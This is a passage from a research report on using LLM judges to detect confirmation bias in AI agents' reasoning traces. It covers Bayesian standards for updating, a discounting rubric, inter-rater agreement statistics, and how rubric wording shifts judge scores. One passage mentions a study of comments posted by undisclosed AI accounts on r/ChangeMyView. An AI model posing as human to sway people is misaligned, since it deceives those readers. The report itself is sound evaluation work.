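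Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, argued more generally that a surprising report should lower trust in its source as well as belief in the hypothesis, so people with different beliefs will come to trust the source to different degrees. Many psychologists had assumed instead that equally strong evidence for and against a belief should cancel out for everyone. In the silver example, someone who was initially only 20% confident in silver should trust the reagent more after a clear solution, with the probability that it is sound rising from 0.50 to 0.57. The two reasoners should then give different weights to the reagent's result on the next sample, even though neither has made a mistake.

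Hahn and Harris also describe a simulation by Olsson in which Bayesian agents learned from the world and from one another. Most reached the truth, but some ended up with a false belief and distrusted everyone who disagreed. So a method that works well on average can still leave a particular reasoner badly wrong.

Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that explanations like that of Jern and colleagues don't cover polarisation that people can predict. On standard Bayesian assumptions, such polarisation is irrational because it violates the martingale property. If the death penalty supporter learns in advance that there will be one study on each side, their confidence should rise to 88% at that point, and reading the studies should not raise it further.

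Dorst argues that predictable polarisation can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it isn't obvious. If that is right, a positive Martingale Score on disputed moral or political questions is weaker evidence of irrationality. But his argument requires giving up some standard Bayesian assumptions, and it doesn't apply to a chemistry test with known error rates.

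### Tests that the agent expects to succeed

A judge also needs a standard for how an agent searches for evidence, because an agent that runs only tests it expects to succeed may seem to be avoiding contrary evidence. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) calls this the positive test strategy, which means checking cases where the hypothesis predicts a "yes".

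In Wason's task, positive tests could never refute the guess "increasing by two", but only because of the rule he chose. If the rule had been "three even numbers", the set 1, 3, 5 would have been a positive test of the same guess and would have refuted it. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have refuted the guess.

Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests are often the better choice when the property is rare and the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 samples contain silver, and that a rule for spotting silver picks out 100 samples, 70 of them correctly. Testing one of those 100 will expose a mistake 30% of the time. Testing one of the other 900 will expose a mistake only about 3% of the time, because just 30 of them contain silver. If p is the share of samples that contain silver, the first kind of test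 is (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose a mistake, which is nine times here.

"Looking for disconfirmation" can therefore mean testing cases where one expects a "no" or running the test most likely to prove one wrong. Klayman and Ha thought that confusing the two had contributed to the dispute between Wason and Wetherick. Adding chloride to suspected silver is a positive test, but it has a real chance of proving the hypothesis wrong. A judge assessing a search therefore needs to estimate how likely each test was to produce an unfavourable result if the hypothesis was wrong. Whether the agent expected a favourable result matters much less.

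### Small updates and large ones

A small update is not a reliable sign of bias, because reasoners can update too little even when they aren't attached to an answer. In experiments from the 1960s that Hahn and Harris review, people saw coloured chips drawn from a bag and judged which of two mixtures the bag held. They had little reason to care which it was, yet they usually changed their estimates in the right direction by less than Bayes' rule required. Some may have misjudged how informative the chips were, and random error in their answers may also have contributed.

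Language models can make the opposite mistake, as Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. They built about 96,000 problems from published data on how drugs affect gene activity, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. In each problem, they showed the model a hypothesis and then up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time. They measured belief updates by asking for the probability of the hypothesis after each result. The right answer came from an experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, which they hid from the model.

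They measured each update by its weight of evidence,

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before),

in units called decibans. A clear solution should have a weight of about −4.8 decibans if the reagent is known to be sound and −2.2 if it is as likely as not to be contaminated. The researchers then compared the weights that the models gave to results with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A slope of 1 means that updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they are too large.

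All the models had slopes below 1. Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without written reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did better, but their updates were still too large. Only a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to give accurate probabilities had a slope close to 1, at 0.89.

The average updates went in the right direction, up after supporting results and down after refuting ones. The models had more trouble telling which results mattered. In the genetics problems, they all gave too much weight to indirect evidence about the same variant. In the drug problems, Claude Opus 5 favoured broad summaries over specific measurements. Some models' final probabilities also depended on the order of the results, with early results counting for more. Letting Qwen3 reason in writing first reduced this effect by about half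 a deciban.

These results don't rule out confirmation bias. The slope combines supporting and refuting results, so a model could overreact to both and still favour one side. The models also received the hypotheses and evidence ready-made, whereas an agent usually proposes the hypothesis it defends and chooses its own tests. But given these results, it is risky to treat a large update as a sign of open-mindedness. If a model usually overreacts, a small update may be one of its more accurate ones.

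### Holding supporting evidence to the same standard

A better test for bias is whether the agent would have held the same flaw against a result it liked. Suppose the silver agent worries about contamination only when the result is unwelcome. After a clear solution, it allows for an even chance of contamination and drops to 71%. After a precipitate, it assumes that the reagent is sound and rises to 89%, although the same worry should have let it rise only to 85%. If contamination really is as likely as not, the agent can expect to end, on average, at

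0.34 × 0.706 + 0.66 × 0.889 ≈ 0.83.

The agent started at 80%, so it can expect to gain about three percentage points by running the test, whereas a fair reasoner can never expect a test to raise its confidence. Each update looks reasonable in isolation, since falling to 71% is right if the reagent is doubtful and rising to 89% is right if it is sound. But no single belief about the reagent justifies both. A small update is easy to explain innocently, because the agent may have trusted the test less than the reader does. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when the agent's trust in the test depends on whether it likes the result.

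*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Extra scrutiny is sometimes fair, because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. In the silver example, the probability of contamination should rise from 50% to 59% after a clear solution and fall to 45% after a precipitate. A fair agent would therefore be somewhat more suspicious of a clear solution, but an agent that suggests contamination after every clear solution and never after a precipitate is being unfair.

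Some flaws can also produce only one kind of error. A dilute sample can prevent a precipitate from forming but can't cause one to form, so an agent that worries about dilution only when nothing forms isn't being inconsistent. The right comparison is with a missing precipitate that supports the agent's preferred conclusion. Suppose the agent had earlier added sulfate to the same sample, seen no precipitate, and ruled out barium. Barium sulfate is about as insoluble as silver chloride, so a sample too dilute to show silver would probably be too dilute to show barium. If the agent accepts the sulfate result without question but blames dilution for the chloride result, it is applying a double standard.

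Few traces contain such a pair, so researchers will usually have to create one. Malberg and colleagues built each of their bias tests from two prompts that were nearly identical except for a deliberate difference. For the chloride test, one prompt could give the agent earlier evidence for silver and the other earlier evidence for barium, whose chloride dissolves. A clear solution would then conflict with the earlier evidence in the first case and fit it in the second. Researchers could run each prompt many times and compare how often the agent mentions dilution.

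### A short rubric

A judge can score discounting by checking whether the agent gave a reason, could have tested that reason, did test it, and applied the same objection to supporting evidence. The judge also needs the relevant standard, such as how often samples on this bench are too weak. The following rubric applies to one contrary result at a time. An agent that never mentions the result has ignored it, which needs a separate label.

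| Score | What the agent did with the contrary result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lowered its confidence about as much as the standard requires, or justified a smaller change with a further test or with evidence already in the trace |
| 1 | Gave a reason that it could have checked, but didn't check it |
| 2 | Gave no reason, or one so vague that no test could have contradicted it |
| 3 | Gave a reason, but accepted a supporting result that had the same flaw |
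| No score | The judge has no basis for deciding how much the result should have counted |

If more than one level fits, the judge gives the highest. Applied to different versions of the silver trace, the rubric gives these scores:

| What the agent did after the clear solution | Score |
|---|---|
| Lowered its confidence in silver to about 57%, with a reagent known to be sound | 0 |
| Wrote "probably too dilute", concentrated the sample and added chloride again | 0 |
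| Wrote "probably too dilute" and answered "silver" | 1 |
| Wrote "something must have gone wrong" and answered "silver" | 2 |
| Wrote "probably too dilute" and answered "silver", after ruling out barium because sulfate gave no precipitate in the same sample | 3 |

In the second version, the judge would need to score a new contrary result separately. If the concentrated sample also stays clear and the agent still answers "silver", the judge has to check what reason the agent gave this time.

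The original silver trace gets a 1, and the two readers who disagreed about it could probably both accept that score. A 1 means that the agent made an excuse it could have tested. It doesn't mean that "silver" was the wrong answer or that the agent was biased. The agent may have had a good reason that it didn't write down, or too few steps left to run another test. A 3 is much stronger evidence of bias, because the inconsistent standard appears in the trace itself.

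Even a score of 3 describes only one trace. Hahn and Harris argue that researchers should speak of a bias only when errors lean the same way on average across a broad range of cases and another available method would be more accurate. By that standard, the rubric can identify suspicious reasoning, but researchers need many scored cases to show that the model is biased. The number and wording of the rubric's levels may also affect the scores.

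### Traces in which the agent was right to discount

A judge that flags every dismissal will get a perfect score on a test set containing only biased traces. If the agent was right to set the evidence aside in half the traces, the same judge will wrongly flag all of those too, so its sensitivity will be 100% but its specificity will be zero. Researchers therefore need traces with justified dismissals as controls to test whether a judge can tell good reasons from bad ones.

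Researchers could make a matched pair of traces on a simulated bench. In both, the agent explains a missing precipitate as "probably too dilute" and answers "silver". In the control, an earlier tool result shows that the last ten samples from the same source were too weak to form a precipitate. In the biased version, that result shows that all ten were strong enough to form one. The control should score 0 because the trace already contains good evidence for the excuse, and the biased version should score at least 1. A judge that bases its score on the word "probably", or on whether the agent kept its hypothesis, will give both traces the same score.

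The example of the two doctors can serve as a harder control. An agent could receive the disease probabilities, the test's error rates and the two conflicting results, then dismiss the less likely result and raise its confidence from 65% to 82%. A judge applying the rule that mixed evidence should lower confidence will wrongly flag this trace. Researchers can calculate the right answer, so they don't need to ask an expert whether the agent seemed fair.

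Other controls could use evidence that hardly matters. Igoe and colleagues had experts rank the types of evidence for their biology problems, from closely related measurements to unrelated controls. A researcher could write traces in which the agent correctly gives almost no weight to an unrelated result. Indirect results would be a more demanding test, since the models in that study tended to give some of them too much weight. A judge may make the same mistake and flag an agent for discounting a result that deserved little weight.

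A test set should also include agents that give up a good hypothesis too easily. If the silver agent lowers its confidence from 80% to 20% because one test with a doubtful reagent left the solution clear, it has overreacted, since its confidence should have fallen only to 71%. A judge that rewards any change of mind will score this trace as highly as a careful one. The rubric above covers only discounting, so researchers would need a separate label for updates that are too large.

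## What agreement between judges and people shows

Most studies that use a judge have people check some of its labels, then report how often the people and the judge agreed. The agreement is meant to show that the unchecked labels can also be trusted. Whether it does depends on how often the two would have agreed by chance, and on whether the people could have noticed what the judge missed.

### Three measures of agreement

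Suppose two people review the same 1,000 labels from a judge and accept or reject each one. Each person rejects 40 labels, but they both reject only two of the same labels.

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 922 | 38 |
| First rater rejects | 38 | 2 |

Percent agreement, written pₒ, is the share of labels on which they gave the same verdict. Here it is (922 + 2) / 1,000 = 92.4%.

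That sounds high, but two people who each rejected 40 labels at random would agree on about 92.3% of them, simply because nearly all their verdicts would be "accept". Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, pₑ is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.9232, so kappa is about 0.01. Random rejection would produce 1.6 shared rejections on average, and these raters had two. If one of them rejected a label, that tells you almost nothing about whether the other did.

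PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 50% however often the raters use each verdict. For two categories it is

PABAK = 2pₒ − 1,

which gives 0.85 in the example. Now take another pair of raters who each reject 78 labels and share 40 of those rejections. They also agree on 92.4% of the labels, and their PABAK is also 0.85. But each of them rejected more than half of the labels that the other rejected, and their kappa is 0.47. PABAK can't tell the two pairs apart, because it is only percent agreement on a different scale.

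### How experts checked the judge behind the 68%

The figures in the first example are close to real ones. Ríos-García and colleagues, whose judge found unused evidence in 68% of traces, had three experts review its work on 25 of the 626 annotated traces. The experts marked the judge's labels and links as correct or incorrect. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 92.6% of the time, with a PABAK of 0.853 and a kappa of 0.067. The experts accepted 95.7% of the annotations, which the paper reports as the agreement between people and the judge. (Another passage in the paper has two experts reviewing all 626 traces, but the tables contain only about 540 labels, less than one per trace, so 25 must be right.)

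Ríos-García and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading here because nearly all the verdicts were "correct", and that PABAK is more informative. They have a point. If a judge made no mistakes and careful reviewers occasionally rejected a good label by accident, the reviewers' kappa would be close to zero. A low kappa therefore doesn't show that the judge's labels are bad.

But a skewed set of verdicts doesn't force kappa to be low either. Two raters who each reject 40 labels out of 1,000 and share 20 of those rejections have a kappa of 0.48. Kappa was low in this study because the experts mostly rejected different annotations. The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many each expert rejected:

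| | Labels rejected | Links rejected | All annotations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 39 of 543 | 56 of 433 | 90.3% |
| Reviewer 2 | 4 of 542 | 1 of 433 | 99.5% |
| Reviewer 3 | 3 of 416 | 14 of 343 | 97.8% |

Reviewer 2 rejected none of the annotations that the other two reviewers rejected. Reviewer 1 rejected 11 of the 17 that Reviewer 3 rejected, compared with about two expected by chance, so these two were probably noticing some of the same mistakes. Their standards still differed a lot. One link in eight is wrong if Reviewer 1 is right, whereas the judge made almost no mistakes if Reviewer 2 is. The average of 95.7% hides this disagreement, and the published results don't show whose standard was better.

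The paper also presents as reassuring the fact that the experts agreed with the judge more often than with one another. That result follows almost automatically from how the review was done. Suppose two experts reject r₁ and r₂ of the judge's annotations, and s of these are the same. The experts then disagree with each other on r₁ + r₂ − 2s annotations, but each disagrees with the judge on an average of only (r₁ + r₂) / 2. Their average agreement with the judge is therefore higher than their agreement with each other whenever s is less than a quarter of r₁ + r₂. For a given number of rejections, this is more likely the less the experts agree about which annotations are wrong. In the example with 1,000 labels, each expert accepts 96% of the judge's labels, although the experts agree with each other on only 92.4%.

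Agreement on single annotations is also weak evidence about whole traces, which the 68% describes. Each reviewed trace had about 39 labels and links in total. If every label and link had a 95.7% chance of being right, independently of the others, only 18% of the diagrams would contain no mistakes. Many mistakes wouldn't change whether a diagram contains a particular pattern, but the published review didn't measure how many would. To find out, the experts would have had to read whole traces and decide for themselves whether the agent left evidence unused.

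### Reviewing the judge's labels

An expert can review a judge's labels and decide whether to accept them, or can label the same traces without seeing the judge's labels so that the two sets can be compared. Reviewing is much faster, but a reviewer may accept a plausible label that they would never have chosen themselves. If reviewers see only the labels the judge produced, they also can't catch the ones it missed.

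The program infers evidence non-uptake from a missing link, but every agreement figure that Ríos-García and colleagues publish concerns labels and links that the judge did produce. They report no test for links it missed. Missed links would make the 68% too high, while wrongly drawn links would make it too low, since they can make unused evidence look used. The 95.7% doesn't show which error is larger.

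The researchers could check this directly and quickly by giving the experts each result that the diagram marks as unused and asking whether the agent relied on it later in the trace.

Ríos-García and colleagues had two experts annotate 773 traces by hand, but for a different purpose. The experts used another list of behaviours, which included planning statements, validation attempts and hallucinations, so their annotations can't show whether the judge missed links. Only one expert annotated each trace, so the annotations also can't show how well two experts would agree when working from scratch.

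Reviewing a judge's labels can also produce a very high kappa. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B as a judge to label eight cognitive biases in 1,532 comments that undisclosed AI accounts had posted on r/ChangeMyView during a field experiment by other researchers. The judge's fairly strict instructions for confirmation bias required a comment to suppress or dismiss counterevidence, not just argue for one side. It found this in 24.4% of the comments. Two annotators then checked 50 of its labels for each bias, and the kappa between the two annotators was 0.841 for confirmation bias.

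The annotators checked the judge's labels rather than labelling the comments from scratch. To get each annotator's labels, Jaidka and Ahmed took the judge's labels and reversed those the annotator had called wrong. They then calculated kappa on the results. For confirmation bias, the published percentages imply that one annotator rejected three labels and the other rejected a different one, so their final labels matched in 46 of the 50 cases. Kappa was high because about half of the judge's labels were positive, which put chance agreement at only about 50%. But nearly all of the agreement came from judge's labels that both annotators had left unchanged. Kappa is −0.03 if it is calculated on the annotators' verdicts instead, as Ríos-García and colleagues did.

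The same thing happened across all eight biases. One annotator rejected 21 of the 399 labels and the other rejected 16, but only two labels were rejected by both. Kappa is about 0.07 for their verdicts, but the paper reports 0.835 for the corrected labels. In the study of scientific agents, the experts' verdicts had a similar pattern, and the reported kappa was 0.067. Agreement appears very different in the two studies only because one calculated kappa from corrected labels and the other from verdicts.

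One advantage of Jaidka and Ahmed's check is that about half of the 50 labels must have been negative, so the annotators had a chance to catch confirmation bias that the judge had missed. Their comments on an earlier version of the prompt also showed that the judge systematically flagged authors who were only describing someone else's bias. A judge of reasoning traces could easily make the same mistake with an agent that writes "I may be dismissing this result too quickly" and then reruns the test. The researchers added rules and examples to the prompt, but tested the new version on the same 400 items that had revealed the problems, so they describe the resulting accuracy figures as an upper bound.

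### Coding without the judge's answer

*BiasTrace* used independent coding. It concerns prejudice about social groups rather than confirmation bias, but its judge had a similar task, which was to decide whether a reasoning trace contained a certain behaviour. Two of the researchers labelled 12 traces, refined their definitions, and then independently labelled 100 more. They compared several judge models with these human labels and chose DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives its results for six of the eight labels, with PABAK worked out from the percentages:

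| Label | Percent agreement | PABAK | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside demographic knowledge | 94% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Group assumption | 84% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Bias acknowledgement | 84% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Outside topical knowledge | 64% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Missing logic | 49% | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Unresolved | 77% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The researchers dropped the last two labels because their kappas were below 0.3. Using percent agreement or PABAK would have led to a different choice, since both are higher for "unresolved" than for "outside topical knowledge", which the researchers kept. Percent agreement on "unresolved" was high mainly because neither the people nor the judge used the label often. The published scores imply that at least one of them applied it to roughly 26 of every 100 traces, and that both applied it to only about three. A single average over all eight labels would have hidden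 this weakness.

The validation has gaps. The paper divides the 100 traces into 21 for choosing the judge and its prompt and 86 for the final test, which add up to 107. The scores in the table come from the full set, so they include traces that the researchers had used to choose the judge and prompt. The researchers describe the agreement between the two people as strong but give kappas only for the 12 pilot traces. Kappa on those traces rose to 1.00 for six labels after the researchers refined the definitions, but they had just used the same traces to settle their differences. Without a figure for the other 100, nobody can tell whether the judge's 0.46 on "bias acknowledgement" is low because the judge is weak or because people also find the label difficult.

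Good agreement on a label doesn't show that the label predicts biased answers. The questions in *BiasTrace* have known answers, so the researchers could check which behaviours predicted a stereotyped wrong answer. The people and the judge agreed fairly well on "group assumption", which covers unsupported claims about a group and is the label closest to openly biased reasoning. This label significantly predicted biased answers when the question left out the information needed to answer it, but not overall. The strongest predictor was "overthinking", or repeatedly doubting and revisiting the same options.

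### When people disagree with one another

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 reason about freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three judge models then compared its reasoning with the Court's. As part of this, they decided whether the reasoning contained each of four legal steps, such as asking whether the restriction on speech was lawful. The students agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was only 0.14.

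Raina and colleagues also attribute the low kappa to skewed categories, since the steps were almost always present. They are right, but the same skew means that the 97% has little value. The published averages imply that the students marked a step as missing in only 13 of 720 ratings, spread over 11 different steps, and that all three never agreed that a step was missing. A judge that wrote "present" every time would have matched 98% of the students' ratings, and the real judges matched the students' consensus 96% to 98% of the time. These figures therefore don't show whether the students or the judges would recognise a missing step.

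When confirmation bias is rare, a judge can have high accuracy and still fail to detect it. If 5% of traces are biased, a judge that never flags anything will be right 95% of the time, but its sensitivity, the share of biased traces it flags, will be zero.

The students also scored from 1 to 5 how thoroughly the model had dealt with each step. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.09 among the students but 0.41 among the judges. The judges' scores correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but aren't a valid substitute for people.

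The judges may well share a mistaken idea of good legal reasoning, but inconsistent students would also produce low correlations. For a rough estimate, treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences in quality. If the students' errors are independent, the reliability of an average over three students is

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23.

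Even a judge that scored every answer's true quality perfectly would then have an expected correlation of only about √0.23 ≈ 0.48 with the students' average. The best judge, GPT-5.5, reached 0.33. The students' scores may therefore be too unreliable to show how good the judges were. Students and judges agreed on which of three prompts produced the most thorough reasoning, so averages over many answers can be informative even when single scores aren't.

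Averaging worked better in a study of teacher interviews. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain in one sentence what a speaker was trying to express. Three trained raters scored each of 60 of these sentences. Depending on the criterion, reliability was 0.49 to 0.55 for a single rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three. An expert deciding whether an agent discounted evidence makes a similar sort of interpretation, so one expert's labels are probably a weak standard for testing a judge.

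Han and colleagues also found that a judge can seem useful for comparing models while being useless for individual answers. Their judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked the five models in roughly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.60), but with only five models this could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The judge's coherence scores were among those that best matched people's overall ranking, yet the judge gave the top score to 59 of the 60 sentences that people rated. Because the judge and the people ranked the same two models lowest, Han and colleagues recommend using judges to screen out poor models. However, two random rankings of five models would share the same bottom two one time in ten.

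In the largest disagreements in this study, the judge read sentences more literally than people did. When one speaker said "oh my god, that's a lot", a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People rated the sentence 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because it added information that the speaker hadn't stated. The judge also gave full marks to some sentences that repeated the speaker's topic but missed the point. A judge that reads an agent's trace this literally may miss evidence that the agent used without mentioning it.

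### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Kappa doesn't show how far a judge's mistakes distort a reported rate. That calculation needs the judge's sensitivity and its specificity, which is the share of unbiased traces it leaves unflagged. The traces it flags include biased ones it caught and unbiased ones it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

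Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Nobody has published these error rates for the judge that annotated the scientific agents, so the rates in the following examples are assumptions. Suppose the judge flags 68% of traces for unused evidence, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The true rate is then

(0.68 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

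The judge mislabels about 13% of the traces, but its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out here, which won't always happen. If the judge often leaves out real links, its specificity will be low. With a specificity of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.95, the same reported rate of 68% would mean a true rate of only 51%.

Rare patterns are more vulnerable. The judge found one-sided confirmation (a commitment with no contradicting evidence) in about 9% of traces on average over the three models. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, which would be respectable for a judge, the true rate is

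(0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 0.05.

More than half of the flagged traces would then be false alarms, because unbiased traces would far outnumber biased ones. If the specificity were 0.91, the judge would flag 9% of traces even if none contained the pattern.

The formula works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the checked traces as on the rest. *BiasTrace* chose traces for human labelling so that about 80% had wrong answers, although the models got only about 10% of all questions wrong. This choice is sensible because it gives the researchers more of the behaviour they want to study. But if the judge finds traces with wrong answers easier or harder to label, its error rates on this sample will differ from those on the full set.

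### When the judge makes different mistakes on different models

A judge that makes the same mistakes at the same rate on every model can still rank the models correctly. But suppose two models each leave evidence unused in 40% of their traces, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. If its specificity is 0.9 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, it will flag 42% of the first model's traces and 60% of the second's, so the second will look much worse even though the true rates are equal.

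Length could easily cause this. A long trace contains more links for the judge to miss, and one missed link may be enough for the program to flag the trace. Ríos-García and colleagues don't break down their agreement figures by model, but the warnings from their automatic checks suggest that the judge annotated some models' traces less cleanly than others. There were 15,878 warnings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1,778 for GPT-OSS-120B, although the researchers had balanced the sample across models. Claude's traces probably contained more annotations, which would explain part of the gap, and most of the warnings concerned inexact quotations. Even so, the judge may not have been equally accurate on both models, which makes it harder to compare their rates of unused evidence, 81% and 35%.

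Half of the roughly 251,000 traces that *BiasTrace* labelled came from GPT-OSS-120B, but people labelled only traces from two Qwen3 models. GPT-OSS-120B's traces averaged 24 or 86 tokens, depending on its effort setting, while the Qwen3 models' traces averaged over 400. The judge's agreement with people on the long traces doesn't show how well it labels the short ones. A study that compares models therefore needs human labels for traces from each one.

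### How many human labels are enough

The number of labels needed depends on how precise the corrected rate has to be. In the example of unused evidence, suppose people label 100 traces with unused evidence and 100 without, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on these traces are 0.9 and 0.8. Uncertainty about these two figures alone gives the corrected rate of 69% a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points. That would be precise enough to show that the pattern is common.

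A sample of 100 unbiased traces would be too small to estimate the rate of one-sided confirmation precisely. With a measured specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true rate could be near zero or near 10%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 730 unbiased traces. Researchers would also need enough biased traces to measure sensitivity. If the true rate is 5%, they would have to label about 2,000 random traces to find 100 biased ones.

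They can save work by sampling flagged and unflagged traces separately:

true rate = flagged rate × share of flagged traces that are biased + unflagged rate × share of unflagged traces that are biased.

If the judge flags few traces, people can check all of them and then a random sample of the unflagged ones. They need this sample because only unflagged traces can show what the judge missed. If people read 25 unflagged traces and find no bias, up to 11% of all unflagged traces could still be biased, at a 95% confidence level. If they read 300 and find none, that limit falls to 1%.

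Researchers should measure sample size in traces rather than annotations, because annotations in the same trace tend to be right or wrong together. The experts who reviewed the scientific agents gave 2,710 verdicts, but on fewer than 1,000 annotations from 25 traces. At least two people should label each trace without seeing the judge's answer or each other's, so that researchers can measure how reliable the human labels are.

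Simulated experiments with known answers can supply some of the labels more cheaply. But a judge that does well on short, clean examples may do much worse on a real run of 90 steps, so researchers would still need people to read some of the long runs.

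## How rubric wording and scales change scores

People usually check a judge's labels under a single rubric. If a researcher lists the score levels in a different order or replaces the numbers with letters, the same judge may score the same text differently, and the earlier agreement figures may no longer apply. Supporters of detailed rubrics think careful wording makes a judge dependable, while critics think it may only make the scores look dependable. Several experiments offer evidence on this by changing a rubric's form while keeping the scored text the same. They used summaries, chat answers and similar texts rather than reasoning traces, so applying their results to confirmation bias is an inference.

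### Order, labels and reference answers

A team at a Chinese financial technology company was using a judge to score a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt, the scores of unrelated answers shifted. This led Li, Dou and colleagues to test what else in a prompt could change a score (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025).

They gave five judges 5,421 responses from four benchmarks (BiGGen Bench, FLASK, MT Bench and Vicuna Bench). The standard prompt described five score levels, listed from 1 to 5, and contained no reference answer. The researchers then changed one feature of the prompt and counted how many scores changed. On BiGGen Bench, the largest of the four, the results were:

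| Judge | Levels listed from 5 to 1 | Levels in random order | Letters A to E | Roman numerals | Top-scoring reference answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |

Most of the changes in order and labels moved a score by only one level. For example, when listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed GPT-4o's score, the average change was 1.2 points. But small changes matter if a single point separates "explained the result away" from "weighed it fairly".

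Qwen3-8B gave nearly half the responses a different score when the rubric listed its levels from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, but its rank correlation with human scores only changed from 0.51 to 0.52. Reporting only the correlation would hide these changes, which would badly affect anyone relying on the score of a single trace.

Adding a reference answer worth full marks changed more scores than most other edits did, but it generally brought them closer to human scores, probably because it showed the judge some of what a good answer contains. Reference answers labelled 1 to 4 instead made several judges more likely to give other responses the same score as the reference. If the same thing happens with reasoning traces, showing a judge an example of badly biased reasoning could lead it to find too much bias in other traces.

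Li, Dou and colleagues recommend using a strong judge, adding a reference answer that would earn full marks, and trying less common formats, such as listing the best level first or labeling levels with letters. The evidence for these formats is mixed, because no change to order or labels raised the rank correlation with human scores for all five judges on both benchmarks that had such scores. The researchers also advise against listing the levels in random order, but on BiGGen Bench GPT-4o agreed with people best when the order was random.

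The experiment has no comparison with an unchanged prompt, so some of the score changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The judges ran at temperature 0, which should make a model choose its most likely words every time, but in practice this doesn't guarantee the same score twice.

### Reversing the direction of the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran seven judges on five benchmarks covering summaries, general chat, and answers whose correctness was known. Each judge scored the responses twice with a normal rubric, which gave a baseline for how much scores vary between runs. Each judge also scored them once with the numbers reversed, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "very poor". The descriptions of good and bad work stayed the same.

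A reversed score r on a five-point scale converts back to a normal one as 6 − r. If a judge follows the descriptions, an excellent summary gets a 5 under the normal rubric and a 1 under the reversed one, which converts back to 5. The researchers measured the effect of reversal as

share of scores repeated with the same rubric − share matching after reversal.

The table below gives results for six of the judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries. The last column is Kendall's tau, which measures how well a judge's ordering of the summaries matches the human ordering (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

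| Judge | Same score on a rerun | Same score after reversal | Drop in points | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 | 0.35 |

Reversing the score scale affected Gemma more than GPT-5.4, although the two look equally robust if one compares only their normal and reversed scores. GPT-5.4 changed 14% of its scores even when the rubric stayed the same, so reversal had little further effect. Gemma almost always gave the same scores until the scale was reversed. Reversal made scores less consistent in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the drop was larger than 2 points in 30.

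The largest drop was on MT-Bench, which uses a scale from 1 to 10. Gemma repeated 96% of its scores on the original scale but matched only 62% of them when the scale was reversed. More levels make an exact match harder, so this doesn't show that a ten-point scale is more vulnerable to reversal. The measure also counts a slip from 5 to 4 the same as a judge scoring as if the scale weren't reversed and giving an excellent summary the worst possible score.

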